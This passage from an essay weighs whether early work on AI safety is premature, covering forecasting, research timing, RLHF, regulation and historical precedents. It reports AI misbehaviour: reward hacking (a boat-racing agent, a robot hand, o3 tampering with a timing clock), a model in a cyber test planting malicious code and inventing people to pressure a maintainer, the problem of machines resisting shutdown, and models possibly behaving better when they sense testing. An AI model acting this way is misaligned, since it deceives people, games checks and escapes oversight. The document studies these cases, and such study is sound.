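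We can't use forecasters' good records on other questions to decide whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. We would need to score around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the more accurate forecaster get the better score.

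Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on intuition isn't such a reason. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, while Price puts it on whoever wants to dismiss the danger. These rules conflict less than they seem to, because Price is mainly asking for attention to the danger and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly resisting coercion. But they do conflict over a compulsory pause, where a mistake in either direction could be very harmful.

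Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numerical probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024). She argues that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and that people who avoid probabilities still act on unstated estimates. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Two weeks before the invasion they gave about 70 per cent, while some commentators still said it wouldn't happen. The forecast was a success, but wars are much more common than extinctions, and the forecasters could draw on news of troop movements.

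One of Hickman's examples supports the use of numbers in a way she didn't intend. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 per cent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times the person's starting figure. Nobody could have caught this if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout. Numbers make beliefs easier to check for consistency, though consistent numbers may still be wrong.

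Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected in the comments, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but thought they should also work if it is high.

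### Tiny chances of vast losses

Another worry is that the formula is too easy to satisfy. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they give up on earth. In the worked example, if *L* is a billion instead of 1,000, acting now is better whenever *p* is above about one in 60 million. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make *L* as large as they like, and could then justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined threat.

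Bengio replies that nobody needs tiny probabilities or infinite losses to worry about AI. In a survey of December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of harm on the scale of extinction, which is a higher risk than people accept from most things. But a decision about a precaution depends on the chance that taking it now makes the difference, which is *p*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) and is smaller than *p*. With *p* at 5 per cent and the other values as before, that chance is 0.3 per cent, which is still an ordinary sort of risk. For a single minor regulation it might be one in a billion, which would raise Pascal's problem again.

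At that scale, nobody can rule out that the precaution makes things slightly worse. Cowen thinks holding back would help China, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would backfire. If either is right, *r*₁ − *r*₂ could be a very small negative number. Multiplying it by a vast *L* gives an enormous result whose sign nobody knows, so the formula is no help.

It helps more when losses are finite and precautions differ in cost. The table uses *L*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ from the worked example and the two medians from the 2022 tournament, and varies the cost.

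| Cost of the precaution | Act now if *p* is above | Median superforecaster (0.38%) | Median AI expert (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17% | Act now | Act now |
| 1 | 1.6% | Wait | Act now |
| 10 | 14% | Wait | Wait |

People who disagree about *p* by a factor of eight can therefore agree to take the cheap precaution now and put off the expensive one. They disagree only about the precaution whose cost falls in between, and a better formula won't settle that disagreement, because there is no agreed basis for estimating *p*. The tournament's participants had months to argue about it and could win money by persuading each other, but according to its organizers, few changed their minds.

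## Whether safety work can start before the machine exists

To use the act-now-or-wait formula, we need some idea of how much danger early work would remove. Many sceptics think it would remove almost none, because engineers make machines safe by testing them, and nobody can test a machine that hasn't been designed. LeCun had this in mind when he compared worrying about alignment with worrying about turbojets in 1920.

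Expert systems, programs that followed thousands of rules which engineers wrote after interviewing specialists, illustrate the objection better than the turbojet does. A research group that tried to make the most advanced AI of 1985 safe would have worked on these systems. It would probably have looked for ways to check the rules for problems, such as two rules that conflicted or a chain of rules that could end in a dangerous command. Even if this research had been excellent, hardly any of it would help with a neural network, which has no written rules to check. If ten designs are equally likely to lead to superintelligence and each safety method suits only one, then on average nine tenths of the methods will be useless. Researchers also can't find out which methods will be useful, because they have no machine to test them on.

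Even people who reject Brooks's conclusion accept much of this. One commenter on *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* thought that safety work was more likely to succeed if it started early, but that much of it, though not all, had to wait until people knew which approaches to human-level AI were promising.

### Work that keeps

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work can wait. He compared people to the nearsighted, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years on a specific safety problem may learn that it was the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value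 of the same research done later, which is about what the example of the ten designs implies.

But Ord thought other work was more valuable when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction should change course soon. A researcher who learns a skill at 25 has longer to use it than one who learns it at 50. Growing the field matters most, since new members can recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well lead to a hundred later hours of work. He guessed that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. These kinds of work also suffer less from nearsightedness, because money, influence and trained people can move to whichever problem turns out to matter.

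Ord was less sure about another reason for starting early, which he calls serial depth. Some research may have to be done in order, however many people work on it, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. But the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, too short to justify starting decades ahead.

Ord's advice depends on when the machine arrives. Going by the surveys of the time, he assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years, which left time for growth. Money invested at 3 per cent a year will buy about 2.4 times as much labour after 30 years, but only 1.3 times as much after ten. If the wait is short, specific research loses less by being early and recruitment has less time to multiply. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for this uncertainty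 with a portfolio of work. That seems sensible, though it gives up the neat division between work for now and work for later.

Ord himself noted that people may need some specific research early on, to find out whether the risk is credible and to earn the respect of other academics. Students also learn research by doing it, and a field needs people doing research as well as recruiting. So even someone who accepts the tenfold discount should want some early technical work, and should expect to throw most of it away.

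### The asteroid and the aliens

Stuart Russell's best-known reply to the sceptics is that people wouldn't put off preparing for other distant dangers. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start working on a response. They would also prepare in advance if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. Russell also reworked Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars into what he thought was a better comparison, a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

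The asteroid is a good answer to someone who thinks that a danger fifty years away is too distant to matter. It is a poor answer to the design-first objection, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass. They also know why an early start helps. A small push along the asteroid's orbit makes it arrive slightly early or late, and the error grows with time. For a nearly circular orbit, and ignoring the pull of the Earth's gravity, a miss requires roughly

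change in speed = Earth's radius / (3 × time until impact)

With ten years to go, that is about 0.7 centimetres per second, and with one year to go, it is ten times as much. Nobody has a law like this for alignment, so the comparison assumes that delay makes the job harder, which is the point in dispute.

An alien arrival is a closer analogy for superintelligence. People would know nothing about the aliens' bodies, weapons or intentions, and could not test a defence against them. They could still build telescopes, train linguists and agree on who would speak for humanity, much as Ord recommends. But they would have been told that the aliens were coming, and the sceptics don't think anyone has received a comparable warning about superintelligence.

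### Leaving the work to the machines

Some people who accept that the danger is real make a newer argument for delay. If AI systems will soon do research better than people, they will be able to do most of the safety research too, so a human researcher today may be wasting a year on a problem that a machine will later solve in an afternoon. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan along these lines, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run many copies of it. The company dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, but the idea has persisted.

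This strengthens Ord's point about nearsightedness, since one of his reasons for waiting was that people might later build better tools. The difficulty is that the same machines will also speed up the research that makes AI more dangerous. Suppose that reaching a dangerous machine would take *T* more years at today's pace, that AI multiplies the pace of safety research by *s*, and that it multiplies the pace of research on capabilities by *c*. The amount of safety work that researchers finish in time, in years at today's pace, is

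*T* × *s* / *c*

If *T* is ten years and AI speeds up both kinds of research fivefold, the dangerous machine arrives in two years, and researchers finish ten years' worth of safety work by then, the same amount as without AI. They gain only if *s* is larger than *c*, which could happen if companies used most of their machines for safety research. But AI tends to do best where a computer can score the result, which suits capabilities research better than research on whether a machine can be trusted. Anything that AI does not speed up, such as passing a law, gets two years instead of ten.

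Outsiders have difficulty measuring how close AI is to automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

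People would also be relying on a machine's alignment research before they knew whether the machine was aligned. They could check its work, and a modestly capable system might be safe enough to use while they did, but somebody has to develop the checks first. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave many technical problems for later, but it is also a reason to start now on methods for detecting bad research by a machine, whether accidental or deliberate.

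### What became of the early research

Researchers have worked on alignment long enough that the results of some of their early bets are now known. The best example for the early-caution argument is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train a machine to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as a backflip.

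Their method starts with a machine that moves more or less at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score *R* that fits the person's choices, on the assumption that

chance of preferring A to B = *e*^(*R*(A)) / (*e*^(*R*(A)) + *e*^(*R*(B)))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the person should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The machine then practises to get the highest score it can, and the person compares more clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips.

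"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared on 12 June 2017, the same day a different group released the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano and colleagues had tested their method, learning from human preferences, on simulated robots and old Atari games. Over the next five years OpenAI researchers adapted it to text, and in 2022 they found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed within the year, and companies have trained most chat assistants since then with some version of the method. So safety researchers developed a useful technique before anybody had built the kind of machine that would need it, which the design-first objection suggests should rarely happen.

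It is less clear how much they gained by being early. Other researchers had published methods for learning from preferences several years before, and someone would probably have tried them on language models eventually. The method also works only as well as the person judging. In one of the first experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, after training that gave more weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, they will reward both. This is likely to get worse as machines take on work that their users don't understand.

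The robot hand is an example of reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, popularised the term. Later that year, OpenAI researchers described a program that played a boat-racing game. It had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race. Although its boat kept catching fire, it beat human players' scores by about 20 per cent.

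By 2025 this behaviour, which had been mostly funny in 2016, was a problem in products that people paid for. On a set of research-engineering tasks, METR caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating in about 30 per cent of its runs. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, o3 tampered with the clock that timed the program. METR asked the model ten times whether the user would have wanted this, and each time it answered no.

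Anyone can make early research look good by citing only its successes, so it is fairer to judge a whole list of problems that someone wrote in advance. Amodei and colleagues listed five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem in 2016 | What the cleaning robot does | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase that is in its way | In 2025 a coding agent deleted a user's live database |
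| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | Common in coding models |
| Oversight of work that is costly to check | Can't ask its owner about every object on the floor | A central problem, because agents produce more than people can read |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Less prominent, since language models learn mostly from text and simulated tasks |
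| Unfamiliar settings | Uses habits from an office in a factory | Models that behave well in conversation can misbehave on long tasks |

Four of the five problems have clearly appeared in systems that work quite differently from any the researchers had at the time. The researchers predicted the problems well, but as with early flight, there has been less success with remedies, and engineers have not fully solved any of them.

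Other early work has found little use so far. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of ideal reasoners, hoping to understand very capable machines before anyone built them. A 2015 paper by its researchers, *Corrigibility*, examined how to give a machine a goal that would not lead it to resist being switched off. They considered adding a bonus to the machine's score so that it would expect the same total whether or not somebody pressed the off switch. But such a machine would also have no reason to keep the switch working, and they did not find a satisfactory solution. *Logical Induction* (2016) described a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The theory is elegant, but no company uses it to train or test a model. MIRI wrote in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it moved most of its effort to policy and public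 communication.

The contrast suggests that the useful early work was on machines that already existed, though they were much weaker than the ones people worried about. Christiano's group experimented with Atari players and simulated robots, roughly as the Wrights did with kites. MIRI's theorists had nothing comparable to experiment on, as the sceptics would have predicted. However, ten years is a short time in which to judge mathematical work. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1854, and engineers had little use for it until Claude Shannon applied it to electrical switches in the 1930s.

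The cases above are only a small part of the early effort, and people still discuss them because they either succeeded or failed in an interesting way. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about 7 million dollars, most of it from Elon Musk, among 37 research teams, and nobody seems to have published an account of what became of them all. If three of the 37 led to something that companies now use, the success rate would be 8 per cent, which is close to Ord's tenth and respectable for research. Nobody can yet judge early work by its real purpose, either. Learning from preferences has made chatbots more helpful and less offensive, but the researchers who worried in 2014 were thinking of machines cleverer than the people who judge them.

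### Is there still no design?

When LeCun asked for a "semi credible design" in 2023, he could say that nobody had a machine worth testing. Safety researchers now have plenty of systems to test, and some of the tests have had bad results.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took actions outside the test that targeted real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task,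 and notes that such behaviour had until recently been "largely theoretical".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had turned on the internet connection and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that there was no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in other runs where one existed. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own records for similar incidents, it found four, all in cybersecurity tests accidentally connected to the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

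The follow-up is more interesting for the design-first objection because it was a proper experiment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, an agent periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the agent carry on, and separately asked it what it was doing.

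With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said real people would be hurt. The exception was the newer Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect it held back partly because it more often noticed that somebody might be testing its alignment.

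They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they could not confirm this without knowing more about the training. Nobody could have made such a finding in 2014. The sceptics were right that researchers learn faster when they have a machine to study, but that is now a reason to do more safety work.

Researchers now have machines to test, but Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them. A sceptic could take this as proof that ten years of early work achieved little, but it could equally mean that the work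 is slow and that people were right to want an early start.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. For widespread, undetected misalignment, it claimed only that people were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.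 They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

METR's verdict can reasonably reassure people who think it is too early to worry, since independent researchers with no obvious reason to be lenient looked for a serious present danger and did not find one. But it is not a good reason to stay calm in the longer run. A more capable model with the same training might also be safe if alignment training were what made the current models safe. But if they are safe because they can't do enough damage, that protection weakens with every improvement, and METR's own measurements show that models are improving fast.

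LeCun objects that all this concerns the wrong machine. He agrees that language models can't be made properly controllable, but he doesn't expect them to lead to superintelligence. He therefore sees their misbehaviour as a problem for the companies that sell them, and thinks we can learn little from it about what comes later. He could be right. The 1985 group could also have tested the expert systems of its day and learned something true about them, but that design later went out of fashion.

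This answer has two difficulties. First, some of the problems have already persisted through one change of design. Researchers first saw reward hacking in programs that played games and steered robots, and later saw it in language models. Such problems arise whenever engineers train a machine to get a high score on an imperfect measure, and a successor to the language model may well learn that way too. Second, Bengio argues that nobody can be sure that human-level AI won't come from "adding some trick on top of current methods".

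The other difficulty is that LeCun has proposed a successor. His machine would predict the consequences of its actions and choose the ones that best achieve an objective while staying within built-in guardrails. This proposal is at least semi-credible, so people can start looking for its weaknesses. Bengio has already described one that any such system might have. The guardrails work well if the machine can easily reach its goal within them, but otherwise it will search for a reading of the rules that lets it reach the goal, as a team of lawyers does with a tax code. A cleverer machine will find more such readings. AISI's experience with nearly impossible tasks supports this concern, although it comes from language models. LeCun may have a good reply, but that would be an argument about how to design guardrails, which people can have now.

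Good behaviour in today's models doesn't settle the matter either. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

### Szilard and Asilomar

Two groups of scientists in the twentieth century tried to guard against a danger from their own research before it arose. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. He soon realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. He didn't know which element might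 do this, but he patented the idea and offered it to the British government so that it would stay secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

This early precaution probably achieved very little, because nobody could make the idea work for several years. Secrecy began to matter after two German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing, but a French team refused. In 1940 he and Enrico Fermi withheld their finding that pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme. By 1940 Szilard was also helping to start the American programme, which used his ideas to build the atomic bomb.

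The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 had a much easier task. Researchers had learned to splice genes from one organism into another only two or three years earlier, and some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. They had already agreed to postpone the most worrying experiments. At the meeting, about 140 people sorted the rest by how dangerous they might be and matched each level with precautions, including using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments continued without any sign of the disease people had feared.

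In 1933 Szilard knew what to fear but had no particular finding to keep secret. His caution had its best chance of working in 1940, when there was a single measurement to withhold. The Asilomar biologists already had the bacteria in their labs, and no one had yet been harmed, so they could be specific about both the danger and the remedy. In that respect AI researchers in 2026 are closer to Asilomar than to Szilard in 1933. But AI companies already have more than a billion users, while the biologists worked mostly in universities, had hardly any products to sell, and could run their riskiest experiments in sealed rooms.

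## What early worry costs, and how precautions can be staged

The Asilomar biologists gave up some months of experiments and worked under stricter laboratory rules for a few years. Critics of early worry about AI think it imposes a much larger burden, and that most of it falls on other people, such as the victims of today's AI systems and companies too small to pay for compliance.

### Distraction from present harms

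The best-known version of the complaint is Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Price criticized. It argues that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

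Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that people can worry about two things at once. They added that the dangers are connected, because if algorithms designed to keep people on their phones are worsening a mental health crisis, every other threat becomes harder to deal with. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. But Price later granted that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose how to spend them, so the reply that people can do both applies less well to budgets than to concern.

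Concern is also the easier of the two to measure. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read about existential risk than in the control group.

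| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the last row gives any support to the distraction complaint, and that support is tentative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent level, about three or four would look true by chance even if all 69 were false. After a correction for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance. The drop disappeared in the third study, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of just one. Throughout, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

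This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But a participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, while an official with one vacancy has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. At least one case suggests that these can shift away from present harms. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, the government wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and fraud is also a present harm.

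*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests asking in such cases whether the supposed effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. Nature's point about investment is weak on causation, because the success of ChatGPT explains the boom more simply.

### Did the worriers speed up the race?

Nature's point about competition is harder to dismiss. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with human-level AI. Several of its staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Early worry therefore helped create two of the companies that have done most to bring powerful AI closer.

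Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, partly admits this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a careful company can raise its competitors' standards, most effectively when it is ahead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. Nobody can say how much later language models would have arrived without OpenAI, since Google had invented the transformer and had the computers. But if they would have arrived several years later, this acceleration may be the largest downside of early worry so far, and most lists of its downsides omit it.

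It is a cost of a particular response, though. Good's discussion group would not have accelerated anything.

### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have brought up the episode ever since.

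Tornado warnings provide some evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore true ones. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado warnings with casualties. They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, even though the individual warnings were quite reasonable.

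The lesson applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning names a county and an hour, so people soon know whether it was false. A warning that AI might end badly at some point this century can't be proven false until 2100, which protects the person who gives it but also gives listeners little reason to be impressed. Someone who predicts catastrophe by 2028 takes a larger risk, because if it doesn't happen, they will have a hard time getting a hearing in 2029, even if the danger has grown.

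False alarms can also do harm directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that some threats turn out to be "figments of cultural and historical pessimism". In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he gave examples of what believing in such threats can lead to, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the American nuclear build-up in response to a "missile gap" that did not exist. Both were drastic actions based on weak evidence, which is more a reason to be careful about what a warning leads to than a reason never to give one.

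Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who want early caution may therefore do better by talking about present harms, which warnings of extinction are said to distract from.

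### Rules for the wrong machine

The European Union's AI Act is a good example for the sceptics. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared the following year and did not fit these categories, because people use it for many purposes. Legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. They decided to presume that a model posed "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about the scale of the largest models at the time.

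That number is out of date too. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The European threshold, which was meant to identify the world's most powerful models, is therefore about a hundred times too low. The Commission can raise it without a new law, which limits the problem. Rules less tied to the details of the technology would have needed less revision. For instance, a duty to report serious accidents would have applied to ChatGPT without rewording.

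### Who gains from the rules?

The number 10²⁵ appeared again in 2026, in an American bill that Anthropic had drafted. David Sacks, the co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objected that it would cover most of Silicon Valley. After Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that ends up serving the industry it supervises. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks meant rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, because audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

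A fixed compliance cost does burden small companies more. If compliance costs 20 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of 10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. But the size of the problem depends on who has to comply. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Sacks himself had written in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Most of his objection would no longer apply if the threshold for compliance rose as the frontier advanced.

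A law that exempts start-ups also exempts small models, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their guardrails.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious for another reason. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down, and the leader of a race has an obvious interest in slowing it. Karpf thinks that continuing the race as before would probably lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. This seems to me the better form of the capture argument, and it supports stricter rules written by someone outside the industry.

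A company's motives don't settle whether its proposal is any good, as the aviation industry's support for the Air Commerce Act showed.

In September, Sacks argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under liability law, a company that harms people pays for the damage. This requires no forecast or new agency, and it adapts to however the technology develops. But a court acts after the harm and can't collect more than the company has, so the threat of a lawsuit offers almost no protection against large, irreversible losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with a passage in which Amodei says he wants both liability and regulation.

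### Two dilemmas about timing

The trouble with the European law is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people, factories and laws depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which considered the motor car and thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could easily have shaped the whole system of roads and cars, but they didn't know what to ask for. By 1980, people who wanted fewer cars in cities did know, but change was much harder because suburbs had grown up around driving.

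Supporters of the too-early argument tend to quote the first half of the dilemma and their opponents the second. Collingridge meant both.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than a hundred experts for a large group of governments, describes a related "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, AI's capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

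Collingridge's cars took decades to remake cities, which at least gave people time to study them. AI gives them less. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then over the two years it might take to write a law and bring it into force, that length grows by a factor of

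2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

So the drafters would write the law for a machine that can do a one-hour task, and inspectors would apply it to one that can do a hundred-hour task. This is a reason to start early, but also to expect the details of an early law to be wrong.

### Planning without a date

Collingridge proposed that, instead of relying on foresight, people should keep the ability to change a technology even after it has spread. They could do this by preferring choices that are easy to correct and avoiding dependence on any one system. A hospital that adopts an AI system but keeps staff who can work without it follows this advice, even if nobody has predicted what might go wrong.

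Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a much more sceptical view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform the economy over decades, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures. They distinguish between new methods, useful applications and adoption, which is the slowest. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings.

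Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals careful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution elsewhere.

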